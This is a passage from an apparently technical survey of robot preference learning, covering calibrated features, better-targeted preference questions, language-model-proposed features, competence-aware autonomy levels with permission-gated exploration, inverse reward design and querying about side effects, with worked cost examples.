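Adding a new feature is not enough if its importance changes with the situation. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach several models to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. FERL learned the same feature for both cups because its input didn't include whether the cup was open. Two models that received this information had almost no error with the closed cup.

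Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, address this kind of preference with *calibrated features*. A calibrated feature takes the ordinary feature and the rest of the state, and returns an adjusted value:

calibrated value = φ′(φ(s), s)

Here φ(s) is the ordinary feature's value in state s, such as the distance to a stove. When the stove is hot, φ′ should return different values at 2 centimetres and at 50, but when it is off, φ′ should return the same value at both because the distance doesn't matter. The person's general preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, so the robot can keep its weights and change only the feature.

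The robot learns φ′ by asking the person which of two situations is better on a particular feature. For example, an empty cup near a laptop is safer for the laptop than a full one. The person can also call the situations equal, which teaches the robot when a feature doesn't matter. Each question concerns one feature, so the person doesn't have to weigh safety against speed.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this with methods that learn a shared representation from several sets of preferences. When context affected one feature, calibrated features needed only a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy, and were up to 15% more accurate after five to ten questions. But these counts exclude the 100 answers that every method received in the first stage of training. When context affected all three features,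 the first stage took 300 answers and the advantage was smaller.

The study with real people had 12 participants, aged 22 to 65. They taught a robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. After 50 practice questions, they answered 100 for each feature. They then rated four versions of the feature without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary version, and the other three were calibrated using their first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers.

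All the calibrated versions were rated higher than the ordinary one (p < 0.05). Ratings were higher with 50 answers than with 25, and levelled off between 50 and 100. Ratings are the only measure of success, since the researchers had no independent record of what each person wanted.

Six of the twelve participants preferred the same general pattern for the distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and five had their own variants. A robot that started from the most common pattern would therefore still need to ask each user.

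The study used a few fixed levels of sharpness and heat. In the simulations, where such properties varied continuously, random questions sometimes missed important situations, and the robot failed to learn that the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is empty. The method also assumes that the robot already has the ordinary feature.

### Asking about a feature that the person taught badly

Information gain can fail for another reason when the robot has the right feature but learned the wrong weight for it. If the demonstrations convinced the robot that the person doesn't care about the laptop, it expects to learn little by asking about it, just as the campus robot gained only 0.08 bits from another question once it was 98% sure of the rule.

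In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues therefore change the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. The robot first uses the variance of its demonstrations and a language model to sort the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. It then approximates its belief about the weights by a bell curve. For a single feature with weight w, the curve has the form

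exp(−½ · λ · (w − μ)²)

where μ is the most plausible weight and λ is the robot's confidence in it. The robot edits the curve separately for each block of features:

| Block | Most plausible weight, μ | Confidence, λ |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the curve is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High if the language model is sure |

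For the last block, λ depends on the language model's ten votes on each feature. If nine of the votes on a fork are "irrelevant", λ for the fork is 0.9 times the median confidence in the well-taught features. The full version also keeps the correlations between the well-taught features.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, so when the robot chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about those features. It also tells the person which feature it is unsure about, asks them to focus on it when comparing two movements, and assumes their answer depends only on that feature.

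Merker and colleagues tested the method with two simulated arms, one carrying a utensil near a stove and the other carrying coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated person neglected one or two of the relevant ones, giving 20 configurations in all. They compared the method with the standard approach, described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which learns from demonstrations first and then chooses questions by information gain.

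Without any explanation, the edited prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain among the 20 configurations was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, where the person had neglected both the distance from a human and the direction the utensil pointed. The 13.0% average is a better guide to what to expect. A version that edited only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full version, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding false lessons about the neglected features.

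### Why explanations stop helping

In the simulations with one underspecified feature, naming that feature increased the reward at first, but the reward fell after a few questions. The answers show that the person wants distance from the laptop, but not how much of that distance they would trade for a more upright cup.

The limit on the weights makes the problem worse. The squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, so increasing one weight leaves less room for the rest. Suppose the person cares equally about four features and the true weights are all 0.5. If a series of answers about the laptop raises the laptop's weight to 0.9, the squares of the other three weights can add up to only 0.19, instead of the correct 0.75. The robot will then sacrifice too much on the other features to avoid the laptop.

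With two underspecified features, explanations neither helped nor hurt much. In this case, the answers could at least show how the person weighs one named feature against the other. When the robot kept its original beliefs and only added explanations, it did worse than the standard method in every setting. The answers didn't account for the trade-offs, and they also no longer corrected what the robot had wrongly learned about irrelevant objects.

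Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot direct the person's attention to more features as the robot becomes more certain. In the coffee example, it could ask a few questions about the laptop alone and then some that involve a trade-off between the cup's distance from the laptop and its angle. They leave open when to make the switch and whether changing the instructions partway would confuse people.

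### The study with people

Twelve people, with an average age of 23.8, tried both the original and the edited prior, each with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a task where the laptop was underspecified and ten about a task where distance from a person was underspecified, so each person gave 80 answers. The questions adapted to their earlier answers.

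The edited prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). They gave about the same benefit alone and helped more together (p = 0.002). Participants also found questions with an explanation easier to answer (p = 0.002), and their workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

The benefit of explanations alone seems to contradict the simulations. One likely reason is that the simulated person without an explanation considered every feature equally, so an explanation could only remove information. Real people, however, may find it hard to follow four features in two moving scenes. The study also stopped after ten questions, which may have been too early for the later decline to outweigh the early benefit.

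The researchers gave the robot the correct list of underspecified features in every condition. A simulated person gave the demonstrations, so the participants hadn't neglected any features themselves. The study shows that better questions help when the robot knows which features are underspecified, but it doesn't test whether a robot can identify those features from real people's demonstrations. The researchers also told participants the four goals of the task, so participants didn't have to work out or express their own preferences.

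Not everyone liked the narrower questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred balancing all the features. The participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly.

### Features proposed by language models

People can often explain a correction more easily than they can demonstrate the feature behind it. *QuickLAP* (2025) gives the example of a driver who slows a car near a construction zone. The driver may be thinking of general safety, the workers, or the speed limit, and the slowdown alone doesn't show which. The method therefore combines the physical correction with what the person says about it.

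*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) uses words to change the feature list. Its language model, GPT-4o, can add missing features, generalise a feature (for example, from distance to a laptop to distance to all electronic devices), or mask features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl. It also writes the code that calculates each new feature.

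The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simple navigation tests, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Asking the same language model for a complete new list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so handling the three kinds of change separately seems to make results more dependable.

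Twelve people then typed corrections for three simulated tasks with a robot arm. They rated the method above the add-only one for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and for performance (p = 0.035). However, they saw the ideal path next to the robot's path, and the researchers had chosen the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model could easily guess such preferences. According to the paper, the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. If someone worries only about a borrowed laptop, the robot may start avoiding their phone as well. The method also ignores how strong a correction is, so "stay even further away" gives it no new information about the weight.

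A language model could supply the extra hypothesis that information gain needs, for example that the campus supervisor cares about door size. The robot can then calculate that asking about a heavy green door would be informative, and the answer will also test the hypothesis. The robot still needs a sensor that measures size, because the language model can write code for a feature only if the robot has the measurements to calculate it.

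In both methods, the person volunteers the explanation. A robot could instead ask for one whenever β is low or a response is unexpected. The supervisor might reply that the door is too heavy, that they pressed the wrong button, or that a colleague has different rules. Each reply calls for a different remedy, although people don't always know or give their real reasons.

### How much work each method requires

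The studies measured effort in different ways and on different tasks, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| What the person does | Amount in the study | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gives feature traces | 10 per feature | Some found the simulator's controls frustrating |
| Compares two situations on one feature | 100 per feature, with little improvement after 50 | 70–90 minutes for two features, including practice and ratings |
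| Compares two movements after the robot names a feature | 10 per task | Physical demand of 3.8 out of 100 |
| Guides the arm after the robot names a feature | 3 demonstrations per task | Physical demand of 31.7 out of 100 |
| Types a correction | 5 per task | No significant difference in ease of use between the methods tested |

Merker and colleagues made the most direct comparison, which was between the two methods in which the robot names a feature. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 6.8 points lower, but this difference was not significant, and it shrank to 2.6 points when physical demand was excluded from the score. The comparison also relied on separate studies with different participants.

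A low-effort answer is useful only if it can supply the information the robot lacks. Ten comparisons are easier to give than ten feature traces, but they can't give the robot a feature that isn't on its list. A typed sentence can name such a feature in seconds, while traces can show the robot how the feature varies from place to place. When the robot can't tell what has gone wrong, it could start by asking for a sentence. If the person replies that their hand slipped, they don't have to give any traces.

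## Restricting behaviour while feedback stays unpredictable

A robot at a closed door can't always wait until someone works out which feature it is missing. Until then, it can limit what it does, for example by opening the door only while a person watches. To do this, it needs an estimate of how often the person objects, but it doesn't need to know why they object.

### Levels of autonomy and what they cost

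A competence-aware system can limit itself by choosing a lower level of autonomy. In their 2022 driving simulation, Basich and colleagues gave the four levels these costs, on top of the cost of the action itself:

| Level | Cost of using it | Extra cost if the person objects |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy (the person drives) | 10 | – |
| Verified (the car asks first) | 2 | 3 |
| Supervised (the person can take over) | 1 | 10 |
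| Unsupervised | 0 | – |

An *autonomy profile* lists the levels of autonomy the planner may use for each action in each state, so the planner can't always use the most efficient one. Some limits are permanent because, for example, the law might forbid autonomous driving near schools, or the car's sensors might fail in snow. Others are tentative, and the system can request permission to relax them as it gains experience.

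Basich and colleagues recommend a strict starting profile where failure would be serious, such as around pedestrians, and a looser one on highways. Allowing only one level for each action makes planning easy but may rule out the best plan. With no limits, planning is slower, and the car may act alone where the person would not want it to. A profile can also make a task impossible. If a robot needs approval for every action and the person never gives it, the robot never moves. Including full human control as a level avoids this, because the person can then complete any action.

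These costs determine the system's competence, which is the best level of autonomy given how the person actually responds. If the person overrides a supervised car with probability p, supervision costs 1 + 10p on average, which is less than the 10 points for handing over when p is below 90%. Driving unsupervised adds no cost, because the simulation assumes that nobody overrides the car at that level. The costs therefore favour driving unsupervised unless the person is better at the manoeuvre than the car. The autonomy profile prevents this where the car is not yet permitted to drive unsupervised.

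### Permission to try a new level

To find its competence, the system sometimes has to try levels that its profile forbids. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, introduced *gated exploration* for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. For a given state and action, the system picks a level at random from the current one and its neighbours, favouring levels that it expects to be cheap.
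2. If the profile already allows that level, nothing changes.
3. If not, the system asks the person for permission and adds the level only if they agree.

For example, a car that the driver rarely overrides on clear days in light traffic might ask to drive unsupervised in those conditions.

Basich and colleagues call a system *level-safe* if its profile contains only levels that the person would allow. They prove that a system that starts out level-safe and uses gated exploration stays level-safe, since it adds a level only after the person has agreed to it. Their proof that the system eventually becomes level-optimal requires continued feedback for every action in every state. It also assumes that:

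- the person's responses follow fixed probabilities;
- the system can reach the best level from its starting profile through neighbouring levels that the person also allows;
- the system stops exploring once more feedback is unlikely to change its choice, and then uses the cheapest level allowed.

Practical constraints may keep the robot from reaching the best level. A supervisor might be happy to let the robot open a door alone but have no time to watch it. The robot then cannot move from verified to unsupervised autonomy, because it must pass through the supervised level between them. Continued feedback is also hard to guarantee, since the lowest and highest levels produce few or no signals.

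Level-safety is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a person "allows" a level if there is any nonzero chance that they will permit it. Suppose a supervisor would let the robot open light doors alone but never heavy ones, and the robot records only that a door is closed. The supervisor sometimes gives permission at closed doors, so the unsupervised level counts as allowed at all of them. After receiving permission at a light door, the robot can add that level to its profile for every closed door. If it then opens a heavy door alone, it is still level-safe, and nobody is there to correct it. Even if no feature is missing, a person who grants permission by mistake 5% of the time "allows" every level they are asked about.

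### Experiments on cost and feedback

The 2020 and 2022 papers both used simulated people. The table leaves out the experiments on refinement.

| Task | States in which the system was level-optimal | Feedback signals |
|---|---|---|
| Campus deliveries, one route (2020) | Almost 100% of reachable states, about 90% of all states | About 275 |
| Campus deliveries, random routes (2020) | Close to 100% of all states | About 375 |
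| Passing an obstacle (2020) | About 90% of all states | Fewer than 60 |
| Passing an obstacle (2022) | 100% of reachable states | Slightly more than 100 |

On the single campus route, the robot initially asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and performed 41.7% unsupervised. By the 25th delivery, it performed half of its actions under supervision. By the 150th, it performed 87.5% unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to the person. The expected cost of a delivery rose briefly at the start and then fell steadily.

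In 2022, Basich and colleagues compared a competence-aware car with one that always drove under supervision. On a fixed route, the competence-aware car had lower average costs after fewer than 40 feedback signals. On random routes, the always-supervised car's demand for feedback grew at a constant rate over 100 trips. The competence-aware car also learned to plan routes that avoided downtown Amherst and the university campus, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more help.

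In both simulations from 2022, the best level was always either full human control or none, so the middle levels were useful only for learning. The simulations also used a rule in place of a person's permission. The car could start driving unsupervised if its estimated chance of an override was below 15% on the navigation map, or below 5% when passing an obstacle. So the experiments didn't test whether people grant permission wisely.

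The rule can also fail to detect a rare missing feature. Suppose the driver takes over in 10% of cases because of a feature that the car doesn't record. On the navigation map, the car would meet the 15% threshold and start driving alone, even in the cases where the driver would have intervened.

### The cost of an unseen feature

A more common missing feature usually makes the system too cautious. Suppose a feature that the car doesn't record triggers an override half the time. With the 2022 costs, and ignoring the cost of the action itself, the car's options are:

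| What the car does | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always hands over | 10 | 10 |
| Asks each time, and hands over if refused | 2 + ½ · (3 + 10) | 8.5 |
| Always drives under supervision | 1 + ½ · 10 | 6 |
| Knows the feature, and drives alone or hands over accordingly | ½ · 0 + ½ · 10 | 5 |

An override carries the same penalty as handing over in the first place, so a car that knows the feature saves only the 1 point for having someone watch. A car that always hands over loses twice as many points as it needs to. Under this scoring, too much restriction is worse than not knowing the feature.

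The conclusion depends on the supervisor being able to step in without harm. If late reactions or near misses raised the average penalty for an override above 18 points, the penalty under supervision would exceed 10 and the car would do better to hand over every time. Knowing the feature would then save 5 points instead of 1.

A planner may also give up control because a task has several steps. That could explain why, in the obstacle simulation by Basich and colleagues, the cars without refinement, which could not distinguish good conditions from bad ones, settled into full human control. The driver called "Cautious" takes over in snow and in rain at night, which is half of all trips if each kind of weather is equally common and day is as common as night. When the driver has control from the start, the whole manoeuvre incurs a penalty of 10 points. If each override covers only one step, three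 steps under supervision incur an average penalty of 18. Handing over is then the best choice for a car that ignores the weather, although a car that took it into account would incur a penalty of only 5.

To get the feedback that would show what it is missing, the car would have to drive under supervision again and lose an extra 8 points per trip. It would lose 240 points collecting 30 records for the first step, the minimum in the 2020 refinement method. If these records revealed the missing feature, the car would save 5 points on each later trip and make up the loss after 48 trips. That might be worthwhile for a daily commute but not for a road the car uses twice a year.

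### Caution about risks that the agent cannot represent

Basich and colleagues argue that a system benefits from respecting limits on its autonomy without knowing the reasons for them. A robot's sensors may not detect black ice on a pavement or an obstacle in dense fog. If a person stops the robot in those places, it can learn to hand control to the person there, even if it has no feature for ice. This makes it safer than a robot that needs a reason before accepting a limit.

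This is a good reason not to treat every override as an error, but the robot learns only how often the person objects in each state it can tell apart. If ice covers the same stretch of pavement all winter, and the robot records its location, caution there is appropriate. If ice appears on 5% of days along the whole route, the overrides are spread thinly over many states. The override rate could then stay below a 15% threshold everywhere, and the robot could walk unsupervised onto the ice. If ice appears on half of all days, the robot may give up the route even on dry days.

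### Planning for the worst case

Another way to be cautious is to plan for the worst case among the goals the person might plausibly have. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this approach for robots whose designer has written down a reward. In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt, grass and the target, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may later drive through lava.

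Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the test environment. The probability that her true weights are w is then proportional to

P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's initial belief about the weights. φ̃ lists the average feature values of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for the other rewards she could have written. The test environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is always zero and the weight for lava has no effect on the result. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the reward.

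It then draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them:

best path = the path with the highest value of (minimum of w · φ(path) over all sampled w)

In an invented example, a robot can cross unknown terrain in 5 steps or go around it in 9, and each step subtracts 1 point. The robot assigns equal probability to the terrain being worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

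| Path | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Across the terrain | −5 | −15 |
| Around it | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the terrain, as if it knew the terrain was harmless, while one that plans for the worst goes around. The second robot would go around even if the terrain were a pot of gold worth 10 points, and would end up 14 points worse off than if it had crossed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be a key part of the solution.

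Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot can open a door or wait, and gives waiting a value of zero under every set of weights. It will open the door only if every sampled set favours opening. If it gives opening a value of zero instead, it will open the door unless every set favours waiting. The choice of zero is usually arbitrary, but here it determines what the robot does when it is unsure. Setting the starting state to zero makes the robot stay put when in doubt. In the experiments, the average feature values from the test environment worked best as the reference point, probably because the new environment was so similar.

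*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that the robot can apply the worst case to whole paths or to each state separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that applying it to each state was much more robust. When the robot picks the worst weights for each state, a sampled set of weights is useful if it assigns low reward to just one kind of dangerous terrain, whereas for whole paths a single set has to assign low reward to every dangerous kind.

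The experiments used small grid worlds in which lava made up 5% of the new environment. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when no feature identified lava and the robot had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could then label lava as "target", and the robot's planner did not receive the measurements that would have distinguished it.

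The campus robot has the same problem if its planner's only information about a door is that it is closed. The robot can then be cautious about all closed doors, but it can't single out the heavy ones. With the driving costs, a worst-case planner would plan as if the person always takes over. It would put the cost of supervision at 11 instead of the true average of 6, so the car would hand over every time.

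### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot can also avoid unwanted changes by asking permission before it plans to change something the person might care about. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into three groups. The robot may change *free* features, such as its own position. It must not change *locked* ones, such as whether a vase is intact. It has not been told whether the person would mind changes to *unknown* features, so it treats them as locked until the person says otherwise.

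The robot does not need to ask about every unknown feature. It considers which ones might turn out to be free to change and finds the best plan in each case. A feature is irrelevant if none of these plans would change it. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. To do so, it could dirty a carpet, or open a door and perhaps move one of two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant because the robot would never choose to move or open them.

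If the robot can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. Regret is how much better the robot could have done with a different question of the same size, and the robot assumes the answers that make this as large as possible. Suppose that the robot has a permitted route of 20 steps. It could instead cross the carpet in 6, go through a door in 12, or go through the door and move a box in 8. These numbers are invented. If it can ask about two features, its options are:

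| It asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the door and box are free, so it takes 12 steps instead of 8 | 4 steps |
| Carpet and box | Only the door and box are free, so it takes 20 steps instead of 8 | 12 steps |
| Door and box | Only the carpet is free, so it takes 20 steps instead of 6 | 14 steps |

It should therefore ask about the carpet and the door.

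This method improves on a plan that is already safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no way to reach its goal that it knows is permitted. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose that two routes share a door, and that one also crosses a carpet while the other requires moving a box. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it may open the door, and a 60% chance each that it may cross the carpet and move the box. If it asks about the door first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. If it starts with the carpet or the box, which are more likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24.

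Both papers start from a list of features that the robot already has, and the 2020 paper assumes that the person understands them too. The robot doesn't know which of these features the person minds it changing. If the person's answer depends on a feature that isn't on the list, the robot's question is ambiguous. For example, a supervisor who cares about weight can't correctly answer "May I open doors?" with a yes or no. Zhang, Durfee and Singh note that permission can depend on other features, such as when interior doors may stay open only while exterior doors are closed, but they leave such cases out of their main method.

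### When asking is better than restricting

Asking the person what they are reacting to takes time once, but the answer may help each time the situation recurs. Suppose the driver from the earlier example needs 20 points' worth of time to explain their overrides and has a 50% chance of naming a feature that the car can measure. If the car would otherwise always hand over control, the explanation saves an average of 2.5 points per encounter and makes up for the driver's time after 8 encounters. If the car would otherwise drive under supervision, the explanation saves an average of only 0.5 points per encounter and needs 40 encounters to make up for that time. Asking is therefore most valuable for common situations in which the car would otherwise hand over control.

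If errors are serious, the car should remain restricted for a while even after it gets an answer. Suppose the driver says "bad weather", and the car's rule for bad weather fits most of their overrides but not all. In 45% of encounters, the car correctly hands over. In the other 55%, it thinks that it can drive alone, but in 5% of all encounters the driver would still have taken over. If each such mistake costs E points, driving alone in the apparently safe cases gives an average cost of

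0.45 · 10 + 0.05 · E = 4.5 + 0.05 · E

If the car stays under supervision in those cases, the average loss is 4.5 + 0.55 · 1 + 0.05 · 10, or 5.55 points, which is still less than the 6 points it lost before it asked. Supervision is the better choice if a mistake loses more than 21 points, and the car would also learn from any further overrides that the rule is incomplete.

A system may also have no time to ask for an explanation. In the 2020 obstacle simulation, Basich and colleagues let the car request approval before it entered the oncoming lane but not once it was there, because stopping to wait for an answer would have been dangerous. The car would have to ask for an explanation before or after the manoeuvre.

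If the person can't name the feature, restriction may be the only immediate option. A driver may feel uneasy without knowing why, or refer to something the car can't measure. The driver can often still judge the situation, so the car can ask for approval each time. Asking carries an average penalty of 8.5 points, which is lower than the penalty for always handing over but higher than the 6 points for supervision. Asking becomes better than supervision if overrides are risky enough to carry an average penalty of more than 15 points each, because the driver decides before the car moves.
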